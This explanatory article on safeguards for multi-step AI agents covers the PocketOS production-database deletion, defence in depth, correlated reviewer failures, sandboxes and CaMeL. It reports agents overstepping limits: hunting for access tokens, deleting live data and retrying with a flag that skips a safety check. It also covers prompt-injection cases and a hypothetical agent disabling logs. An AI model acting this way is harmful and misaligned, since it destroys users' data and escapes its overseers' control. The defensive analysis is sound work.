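# Layered safeguards and human roles for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks

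## How an agent carries out a task, and how the task goes wrong

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions through software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent asked to "fix the failing tests" opens files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the errors and edits again, and may continue for a long time. Agents also send email, book travel, change databases and operate company systems, often with nobody watching each step.

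Because these actions have real effects, developers add safeguards. Some limit what the agent can reach, some check its actions automatically, and some rely on a person to approve, supervise or review the work. Which safeguards help depends on how tasks go wrong, which depends on how the agent works.

### The agent cycle

An agent has two main parts. The model takes in text and produces text, and cannot delete a file by itself. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its actions, enforces permissions and keeps records. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

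1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working folder and the permissions in force, and the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is one action it asks the harness to carry out, such as running a command.
3. The harness carries out the tool call and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
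4. The model reads the longer prompt and produces its next output. The cycle repeats until that output is a message for the user.

A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues from there. Details left out of the shorter version can no longer guide later steps. The trace is the record of an agent's steps that a person or program can inspect.

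Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call this cycle "easy to draw and hard to validate". On each pass the model has to pick a sensible next step, specify the right file or account, and notice when a result is incomplete or hostile. It also has to remember earlier facts and stop for the right reason. Zhu and Cai treat the model as one component of a system that also includes the harness, the environment and whoever delegated the task. The harness can greatly affect how often a model goes beyond its task. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside several coding products, and it did so in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product.

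### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, keeps an internal log of agent misbehavior. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on that log and gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

One way a task goes wrong is overeagerness, where the agent tries to help with the task but goes beyond what the user authorized. In one logged case, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens without asking. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what it is acting on, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy. In another logged case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to someone else.

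The third cause is prompt injection, in which material the agent reads contains hidden instructions meant to divert it from its user's task. Anthropic gives the example of a file that tells the agent to post the contents of ".env", which typically holds passwords and keys, to a web address "for validation". The agent cycle makes this possible because it puts the results of tool calls into the same prompt as the user's request.

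The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal no user gave it. In a hypothetical example, an agent switches off logging so that nobody can see it working toward that goal. In the first half of 2026, around the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had not seen this in practice, though it tests for it in every model it releases. That statement covers only Anthropic's own models.

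Overeager actions are hard to catch because there is no hostile reasoning to find. Qu and colleagues show this with a request to tidy up a folder of five files. Two files were junk, two belonged to the project, and the fifth was an old-looking backup that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of four agent products deleted the backup, but by the usual measure they had still completed the task because the junk was gone.

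To test how much the wording of the request mattered, the same researchers then gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pairs of prompts that were identical except for one block of text stating what the agent had permission to do. Claude Code overstepped 17.1% of the time without the block and never did with it.

### Vague instructions

People rarely write such a block. Much of what looks like overeagerness or an honest mistake begins with a request that leaves something unspecified. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched their names against a pattern and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

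Everyday verbs can also be ambiguous. Test instructions in *AgentAbstain* (2026) included "finalize", which can mean saving a document or sending it, and "clear", which can mean archiving or deleting. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash forwarded an email and saved a medical chart record without asking which meaning was intended. In *CONTRA* (2026), a study of personal assistants, agents occasionally took an incomplete instruction to an extreme and deleted files or messages in bulk. Harmful actions were more likely when a timer triggered the agent than when a user had just written to it, because agents seldom asked the user for confirmation in timed runs.

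Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* with 69 system-administration tasks based on documented incidents, known security flaws and the behavior of real tools. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each task, varying how clearly it named the action, how clearly it named the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or reach a shared system. Five combinations of agent and model then ran the tasks with no one confirming their actions. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task needed.

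Those rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because 30 of the 32 versions left the action or the target at least partly unspecified. The differences between versions are more informative. Unclear targets were the main source of wrong-target actions. Wording that signaled a shared production system, which would make a careful engineer slow down, barely made the agents less likely to act.

Asking more questions would help agents, up to a point. *AgentAbstain* also records an agent delaying a harmless action by asking for clarification it did not need.

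### Why many steps matter

If each step of a task independently succeeds with probability *p*, a single failure ruins the result, and nobody repairs errors, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time. That falls below 50% at 69 steps and to about 37% at 100. To complete a 50-step task 90% of the time, an agent would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time.

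This calculation is a baseline, and real agents can do better or worse. It is too pessimistic in ignoring that agents correct themselves. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game used to test agents, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after a lot of trial and error. They did worse at preparing ahead and at remembering late details, where no error message prompted them. This matters for safety because many harmful actions produce no error message. For example, a command that deletes the wrong branch still reports success.

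The sum is too hopeful in treating errors as independent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) gives the following rates at which an agent's next step is wrong:

| Type of task | After a correct step | After a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Operating a computer | 5.3% | 58.1% |

Part of the jump could reflect hard stretches of a task, where any step is likely to fail. But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also found that a model's own earlier mistakes raised the chance of new ones, even when the model was given the plan and all the knowledge it needed and only had to carry out the steps. The experiments separated this effect from the general decline in performance that comes with longer text.

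Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long run is sometimes a result of failures as well as a cause of them.

Their main study traced 95 failed runs back to the point where the error entered, which was a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. These results call for caution because the sample contains only failures, so the study cannot measure how often agents notice a mistake and recover, and because a language model, Claude, did the annotation.

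Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. Only two of the agent's 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent.

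### Reversibility and blast radius

How much harm an error does depends on what it affects. An action's blast radius is how much damage it can do if it is wrong. Its reversibility is whether someone can undo it, and how quickly and easily. If an agent deletes a source file that a version-control system tracks, a programmer can restore it with one command. Deleting the only copy of a password file, as in the tidying test, does lasting harm, and sending an email can't be undone either.

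The worst cases cause widespread damage that cannot be undone. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server deleted a finished season and months of work, and the show could not air.

### The PocketOS deletion

The best-documented case of this kind had a milder ending. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with a hosting company called Railway. On April 24, 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database), Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that customers depended on.

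The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes, when it found that a credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It found the access token it needed in a file unrelated to its task, then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

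On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the businesses had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. Crane restored it and spent the day helping clients rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. On Sunday, Crane reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that Cooper's team restored the data within 30 minutes of that contact.

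Accounts differ about the credential. Crane writes that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, that nothing warned the company it could also delete volumes, and that Railway offered no way to narrow a token's powers. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but that this token had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. Both agree that a token created for one small job could destroy everything. In a later retelling, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) writes that the agent found an Amazon Web Services key, which contradicts both first-hand accounts.

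Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane believed they had been deleted along with the volume that held them, and cited a warning in Railway's own documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site whether or not a customer sets up backups. The data did come back, which supports Railway's version, but Crane had no way of knowing that on the day.

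Not every deletion would have been recoverable. A user who had erased data from inside a running database asked for the same recovery in a thread on Railway's help forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A reply called the cases "two very different scenarios", because Railway's snapshots protect against the loss of a whole volume.

Why the agent did it is harder to establish. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, whose author went through the session log with Crane, warns that a fluent explanation after the fact may have no connection to what caused the action. (ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents.) The agent's actions are consistent with overeagerness, since nobody had asked it to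 delete anything or offered it the token. If it really did guess, it also made an honest mistake about how much the deletion would affect.

Ji and colleagues treat the deletion as a case of vague instructions, because the request did not limit the agent to staging. That can be only part of the explanation, because the project's rules told the agent never to guess. The rules also forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested, although the rule as the agent quoted it mentions only commands for git, the version-control system, and the deletion was not a git command.

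Something could have stopped the deletion, or limited the harm, at each of these points:

1. The agent could have reported the credential mismatch and waited for an answer.
2. PocketOS could have kept the token out of files the agent was able to read.
3. A token limited to domains, or to the staging environment, would have led Railway's system to refuse the request.
4. The harness could have blocked the command or held it until a person approved it.
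5. Railway's system could have demanded a confirmation that the agent had no way of supplying.
6. Railway could have delayed the deletion, leaving time to cancel it.
7. A recent backup outside the volume, within Crane's own reach, would have cut the outage short.

Several of these protections existed that Friday, but they didn't cover the agent's request. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands in its documentation. Railway offered tokens with narrower permissions, and its dashboard delayed every volume deletion for 48 hours so that the user could undo it. The agent's request went through an older programming interface that had no such delay. Railway added one within days.

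## When several safeguards protect better than one

None of the protections that might have prevented the PocketOS deletion stopped it, although one working safeguard could have been enough. Engineers in dangerous industries assume that any safeguard will sometimes fail, so they combine several in the hope that one catches what another misses. They call this defence in depth.

### Defence in depth in nuclear and chemical plants

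The US nuclear regulator, the NRC (2016), traces the idea of defense in depth to First World War trench warfare and its use in nuclear safety to the 1950s. In a 1957 report on reactor accidents, the NRC's predecessor wrote that even if a series of failures destroyed a reactor core, the public would be safe unless "two additional lines of defense were also breached". The NRC's current definition, in *Defense in depth*, requires independent layers so that operators never rely on one alone, however robust it is.

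A fuller account, the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), comes from an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It has five levels, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails:

1. Prevent abnormal operation, through cautious design and good construction.
2. Detect abnormal operation and bring it under control.
3. Control the accidents that designers anticipated, using dedicated safety systems.
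4. Limit severe accidents that go beyond what designers anticipated.
5. Reduce the harm from a release of radioactive material, through emergency response outside the plant.

Prevention takes priority because a plant generally performs worse once it has left its normal state, which makes later measures less predictable. Agents are similar, in that one wrong step tends to be followed by more.

In a related method called layers of protection analysis, chemical engineers multiply safeguards' failure rates to estimate how often a hazard would get past all of them. A safeguard counts only if it is independent of the other safeguards and of whatever started the trouble. By that standard, the written rule telling Cursor's agent never to guess was not a layer of protection against bad guesses, because the agent that made the guesses also had to apply the rule.

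### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of defence in depth comes from the psychologist James Reason (2000), who in *Human error* compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice is solid at that spot. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

Reason gave two causes for the holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually brief. Latent conditions are weaknesses created by the decisions of designers, managers and procedure writers, and they can lie dormant for years. Reason drew this distinction for people, but it also fits agents. At PocketOS, the active failure was the agent's delete request. The latent conditions included an access token with power over the whole account and an older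 programming interface that deleted volumes immediately.

The distinction matters because specific unsafe acts are hard to foresee, whereas people can find and fix latent conditions before an accident. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates the point where an agent's failure becomes visible from the point where its cause was introduced. For example, an agent may overstep during a task because someone gave it too much access weeks earlier.

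### A second layer and a second copy

A safeguard layer is a measure that can prevent, stop or repair a harmful action even when other measures have failed. A narrow access token prevents some actions altogether. An automated reviewer is a model or program that judges an agent's proposed action and can stop it just before it happens. A backup repairs damage afterward.

Detection protects nothing without a response. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* makes this point about nuclear sites, where barriers that detect or delay an intruder are not independent layers because they all need someone to respond. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an alarm would have helped only if something had also delayed the deletion until a person could act. The alarm, the delay and the person would together have formed one layer.

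A second copy of a safeguard also adds less protection than a second layer. Two backup disks protect against one disk breaking, but not against a program that writes corrupted data to both. Nuclear engineers therefore use different remedies for different threats. The IAEA recommends keeping duplicate equipment physically apart to protect against fires and floods. It recommends diversity, meaning equipment that does the job in a different way, to protect against mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance.

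### What a layer is worth

Layering is standard advice, but as a line in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has it, "nobody says what a layer is worth". If layers fail independently, multiplication gives the answer. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of dangerous actions. Together they miss

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Layered safeguards protect less well when a single cause defeats several of them at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Hurry is a familiar example in hospitals. *Swiss cheese model*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a hurried technologist who mislabels an X-ray, a hurried surgeon who does not notice, and staff who rush through marking the operating site.

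Suppose now that 5% of dangerous actions defeat all three layers through a common cause, while each layer still misses 10% overall:

1. Half of each layer's misses come from the common cause. The other half, equal to 5% of all dangerous actions, fall among the remaining 95%.
2. Among that 95%, each layer's miss rate is therefore 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.26%.
3. If the layers fail independently there, all three miss 0.0526³, or about 0.015%, of those actions.
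4. The total is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.0501, or about 5.0%.

That is fifty times as many misses as before, although testing each layer alone would give the same 10% in both cases.

When most misses share a cause, adding a mediocre safeguard of a different kind can help more than adding a good one of the same kind. A fourth layer with the same weakness and the same 10% miss rate would lower the total miss rate only from 5.01% to 5.00%. A layer that missed half of all dangerous actions, but independently of the others, would lower it to about 2.5%.

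Two layers can also overlap without a neat split between common and separate causes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for layers that miss shares *p₁* and *p₂* of the same inputs:

P(both miss) = *p₁p₂* + ρ√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

Here ρ is the correlation between the layers' misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the layers miss exactly the same inputs. For two layers that each miss 10%, a correlation of 0.5 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 5.5%. The second layer still stops some of what the first lets through. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested stacked safeguards around chatbots. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell, the stacked safeguards let through more attacks than expected from their separate results.

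### Which layers act on which causes

The four causes of dangerous actions call for different layers. The entries below are deduced from how each safeguard works, not measured. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach.

| Measure | Job | Overeager action | Honest mistake | Prompt injection | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
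| Written limits in the instructions | Prevents | Helps | Helps if they name the target | Little | Nothing |
| Narrow permissions and a sandbox | Prevents | Caps the harm | Caps the harm | Caps the harm | Caps the harm |
| Scan for hidden instructions | Detects | Nothing | Nothing | Helps if something acts on the warning | Nothing |
| Fixed rules against certain commands | Stops | Helps if the rules cover the command | Nothing if only the target is wrong | Helps if the rules cover the command | Little if the agent looks for a way around |
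| Automated reviewer | Stops | Helps | Helps if it can identify the target | Helps | Helps unless it has the same fault |
| A person's approval | Stops | Helps | Helps if the person knows the target | Helps | Helps if the action looks wrong |
| Backups and delayed deletion | Repairs | Restores deleted data | Restores deleted data | Nothing for leaked data | Little if the agent can reach them |

Installing three different scanners for hidden instructions would give a company no extra protection against a deletion like the one at PocketOS, where there was no attacker. Written limits stopped Claude Code from overstepping in the paired prompts that Qu and colleagues tested, but they depend on the model trying to comply, so they may fail when an attacker's hidden instructions redirect it.

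Blocking an action is more general because, as Anthropic points out, a block works whatever caused the action, provided the reviewer recognizes it as dangerous. Limits on what the agent can reach work even when the reviewer misses the danger, but they allow both good and bad actions within their bounds. An agent with permission to delete files in one folder can still delete the wrong file there.

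### The case for adding a layer

The argument for adding another layer rests on three premises:

- Each layer works against at least some of the dangers at issue.
- The layers' failures are sufficiently independent.
- Adding a layer does not weaken the others.

#### Whether each layer works

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested whether checks on agents' actions fail independently. Yang ran 1,119 agent actions, including 560 that a safeguard should block, through 174 text-matching rules and four automated reviewers built on language models.

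The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two of the test set's three collections. In the third, which covered cloud accounts, databases and similar systems, they missed 52.9% because their designers had not targeted that area. A layer's miss rate therefore means little unless you know which dangers the test contained. The PocketOS rule about git commands had the same kind of gap.

A layer's score when tested alone can also be a poor guide to what it adds to other layers. Yang added a pack of cloud rules that lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting an action sent to a person as a miss, but the pack caught nothing that any group of three reviewers had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions by itself, yet it caught two or three that each group had missed.

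A layer may also depend on the one after it. One of Yang's reviewers sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person instead of deciding. Its miss rate is 1.4%, the lowest of the four, if that person stops all of them, but 9.8% if nobody is there to stop them.

#### Whether the layers fail independently

Yang's central result concerns pairs of safeguards. These figures count an action sent to a person as caught:

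| Pair | Misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one reviewer | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two reviewers | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Each reviewer in the second pair missed about half of what the other missed. This matches the worked example above, where half of each layer's misses had a common cause. Where Yang had good records of which model answered, the misses of reviewers from different companies overlapped about as much as those of reviewers from the same company.

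One explanation for the excess overlap is that language models learn from similar data in similar ways. Another is that some actions are hard for anyone to judge. Yang could not separate the two effects, because the share attributed to difficulty ranged from 31.8% to 61.8% depending on the method.

Human programmers can make the same mistakes even when they share no software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared programs that different people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. In a newer study of code from twelve AI models, Nogueira and colleagues found that a majority vote among five programs improved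 reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

The evidence that rules and reviewers fail independently is weaker than the evidence that reviewers' failures overlap. Yang detected no correlation between rules and reviewers, but the data were too sparse to exclude one. On another team's collection of risky code, where every safeguard missed most cases, the failures of rules and reviewers were only about midway between full overlap and independence.

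Yang's tests also did not include an attacker who adapts to the safeguards. The Swiss cheese model has a similar limitation. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that the holes open and close at random, and that the model draws attention to chance rather than deliberate action. Chance describes honest mistakes reasonably well, but someone who writes a prompt injection can search for the places where the holes line up, and a misaligned AI model might do the same. An overlap measured on ordinary errors could therefore badly understate the risk from either.

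*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) looked for common causes of failure by checking seven methods of making the model itself safe against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a model pretending during training to share its developers' goals. Three of the cheaper methods were vulnerable to almost all the same conditions: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. One condition, in which a model carries its safety training over to new situations in a dangerous way, threatened six of the seven methods.

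Dung and Mai reached these results by reasoning rather than experiment, and call them exploratory. Still, the overlap is a good reason to count a model's safety training as roughly one layer, however many of the cheap methods it uses.

Designers can make failures more independent by separating what the layers depend on, for example by keeping backups under an account the agent cannot use. They can also separate the information each layer receives. Anthropic withholds the results of tool calls from the automated reviewer in Claude Code, so that a planted instruction that takes control of the agent does not also reach the reviewer. Sharing parts between layers makes failures less independent. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) warns that small reactors on one site may be more prone to common-cause failures, and lists a shared control room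 among the things to consider. For agents, a settings file that controls several safeguards poses a similar risk, especially if the agent can edit it.

#### Whether a new layer weakens the others

People may check less carefully when they know another check exists. Suppose a person working alone misses 10% of dangerous actions, and a company adds an automated reviewer that misses 40%, independently of the person. If the person stays equally careful, the pair misses 4%. If the person relaxes and misses 30%, the pair misses 12%, which is more than the 10% the person missed alone.

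The break-even point is the person's old miss rate divided by the reviewer's miss rate, here 25%. The better the reviewer, the more the person can relax before the pair does worse than the person originally did. If the reviewer missed only 10%, the pair would do no worse even if the person stopped looking.

Adding layers also increases false alarms, because any one layer can block an action. If three layers each block 2% of harmless actions independently, together they block 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. Over 300 harmless tool calls, that is about 18 interruptions, compared with 6 for a single layer. Each interruption takes time, and a user who tires of them may switch a safeguard off. Claude Code, for instance, has a setting that disables all its permission prompts.

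In nuclear practice, according to the IAEA's 1996 account, having several safeguards does not justify running a plant when one is missing, and plans for managing an accident must not excuse poor design at an earlier level. The equivalent for AI agents would be not to widen an agent's access merely because a reviewer now watches it. A company that gives its agents more power each time it adds a safeguard may end up no safer than before.

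### Objections from Perrow and Leveson

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are to be expected in some systems, however hard people try to prevent them, because the parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and trouble spreads too fast for anyone to intervene. Safety devices can make matters worse because they add parts with interactions of their own.

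A safeguard that blocks an action also gives the agent a new problem to solve, so its designer has to consider what the agent will try next. In a case from Anthropic's log, a safety check stopped an agent from deploying software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. The agent at PocketOS treated a credential mismatch as a fault to repair, even though credentials exist to keep the wrong users out.

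Perrow's argument is weaker against some safeguards than others. A 48-hour delay before deletion adds little complexity and gives people time to intervene, which they lack in the systems Perrow considered dangerous. Reason also described aircraft carriers, air traffic control centers and nuclear plants that did complex work under time pressure for years with almost no catastrophic failures. But researchers chose those organizations because they had succeeded, so these cases show that people can manage complexity, not how often they do.

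Nancy Leveson, who ran the programming experiment with Knight, objects to the Swiss cheese model, calling it a reinvention of a 1930s model in which an accident is a row of falling dominoes. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, lists Leveson's charges, including that Reason's model assumes a chain of failures, each leading to the next, and neglects the wider system. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* also classes both the domino and Swiss cheese models as chain-of-event models.

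Hopkins replies that a falling domino knocks over the next one, whereas the failure of one barrier in Reason's model normally leaves the next standing. Each failure is necessary for the accident, but none is enough to cause it alone. Hopkins adds that latent conditions are the same failings of the wider system that Leveson accuses Reason of ignoring. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) also conclude in *Good and bad reasons* that the model remains relevant despite its critics.

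Hopkins is right about the dominoes, but Leveson's own approach, which treats accidents as failures of control, is better at finding dangers where no part is broken. Railway's older interface worked as built when it received a valid token and deleted the volume. A reviewer looking for broken safeguards before the accident might have missed it, but starting from a requirement such as "no agent can delete production data without outside confirmation" would have meant having to ask what enforced it.

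Hopkins also concedes that barriers are often not fully independent, and that when one fails, the rest sometimes fail with it. An agent's credentials are a likely place for this to happen. A token that lets an agent delete a database may also let it remove the backups and turn off the logs.

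## Limits on what an agent can reach, and ways to undo what it did

Limiting an agent's access protects a system even when nobody recognizes an action as dangerous, and backups and other means of repair help after damage occurs.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack that only limits on access could have stopped. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and tricked them into running it in Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to send a file of cloud-computing credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 attempts. Checks on the model's behavior look for departures from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would still have stopped the leak.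 The exercise repeated a single prompt, so its result doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in general.

### One command in a sandbox

Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, the typed commands used to operate a computer. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an attack that such a sandbox must withstand. The agent follows a project's instructions to fetch files with a software package before running the tests, and the package secretly sends out all the data it can reach. Willison doubts that any automated reviewer could stop this, because the command looks like ordinary setup.

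Suppose Claude Code runs such a command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* and the company's later account of containment describe the default limits, which would apply as follows:

1. The harness starts the command inside the sandbox. The operating system applies the same limits to every program that the command starts, including the malicious one.
2. The program writes to the project folder. The operating system allows this, so the project itself can suffer damage.
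3. The program tries to change a file elsewhere, such as one that runs whenever the user logs in. The operating system refuses.
4. The program reads a private key stored outside the project. The default limits are looser for reading than for writing, so this can succeed unless the user has blocked that location.
5. The program tries to send the key to an attacker. The sandbox has no direct internet connection, only a channel to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays traffic. The proxy finds that the address is not on its approved list and asks the user whether to allow it.

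The file and network limits depend on each other. The program in step 5 would send the key out over the network if there were no network limit, and it could tamper with the system around it and escape the sandbox if there were no file limit.

Step 5 can still leave the decision to a person, and a tired user may click "allow". Claude Code also has a process outside the sandbox that decides which commands to confine, and Anthropic concedes that a persuasive injected prompt could get a command to run unconfined. The first version of Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, had no component that could grant exceptions. It ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which could access only the folder the user had chosen. Anthropic reasoned that programmers can often judge a shell command, but most office workers can't.

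According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in sandbox does not cover Claude Code's own file-editing tools or the outside tools that users connect, so it is not enough for a fully unattended run. Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine closes that gap. Even then, an agent that can edit its own configuration files may be able to plant commands that run outside the sandbox the next time someone starts the agent.

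An agent can also leak data through an approved address. Outsiders reported one such flaw in Cowork to Anthropic. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for Anthropic's own service. Cowork needs that service to run, so the proxy let the traffic through, and Claude uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The sandbox had worked as designed, and Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants access to every function available there, including file uploads. The repaired proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token.

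### Access for one task

The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the access its job requires. Much of the work of applying it to agents is replacing powerful, long-lived credentials with narrow, temporary ones.

In the cloud version of Claude Code, for example, the user's real GitHub token, which gives access to their code repositories, never enters the sandbox. The agent gets a limited credential instead. When it tries to upload code, a proxy checks the credential and the destination, including whether the branch is the one set for the task. The proxy attaches the real token and forwards the request only if these checks pass. The agent can still upload bad code to that branch, but it doesn't have the real token to use elsewhere.

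Cowork likewise gives each session its own token, with reduced permissions and separate from the user's credentials. If a token expires when its session ends, an agent that finds it in an old file weeks later can't use it.

Separate test and production systems let an agent make mistakes on data that nobody depends on. This separation fails if the agent can get credentials for production. The agent at PocketOS was working in staging when it found a token that gave it access to production. A safer arrangement gives the agent full access to a test copy and read-only or no access to the live database, while a separate process with its own credentials moves changes into production. Read-only access still allows a leak if the agent can also send data out.

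### Labels on data

Some tasks need both private data and an outgoing channel. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers and send replies, so it couldn't do its job if either were blocked. Information-flow control handles such cases by labeling data and restricting where data with a given label may go.

Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1970s, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) sets out how it applies to agents. Labels can record whether a piece of data is trustworthy and who may read it. When the agent derives something new, *z*, from *x* and *y*, the result takes the combined label:

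ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

The symbol ⊔ stands for the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. If either source is untrusted, so is the result. If Ann and Bob may read *x*, and Bob and Carol may read *y*, then only Bob may read *z*. Before a tool call sends data out, the harness checks that every recipient is a permitted reader.

This works badly in an ordinary agent because the model reads everything in one long prompt. After a single message from a stranger, the harness has to treat everything the model writes as possibly influenced by that message, so it blocks legitimate work.

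### CaMeL and an email task

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL (2025) to avoid this problem. *CaMeLoT* (2026), one of its successors, explains that CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and never sees untrusted material. A quarantined model reads that material but cannot use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and tracks the labels.

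Suppose a user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for at our last meeting. His address is in the meeting notes." Someone outside the company has added a line to the notes telling any AI system to use a different address.

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program: open the notes, extract Bob's address, extract the name of the document, fetch the document and send it to that address.
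2. The interpreter opens the notes and labels their contents with where they came from and who may read them.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes to find the address. The planted line fools it, and it returns the attacker's address.
4. The interpreter stores that address as a piece of data, labeled as coming from the notes. The address cannot add a step to the program, and the privileged model never sees the planted line.
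5. Before sending, the interpreter compares the recipient with the people who may read the document. The attacker is not among them, so it blocks the email.

The two-model design keeps the attacker from changing the plan, and the labels keep the attacker from redirecting private data. But if the planted line had named a different document that Bob was also allowed to read, the check in step 5 would have passed and Bob would have received the wrong file. The scheme also relies on someone having labeled the document correctly.

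Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a standard set of office-style tasks and prompt-injection attacks, while an undefended agent completed 84%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in that test. The gap in completed tasks may since have narrowed, because *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

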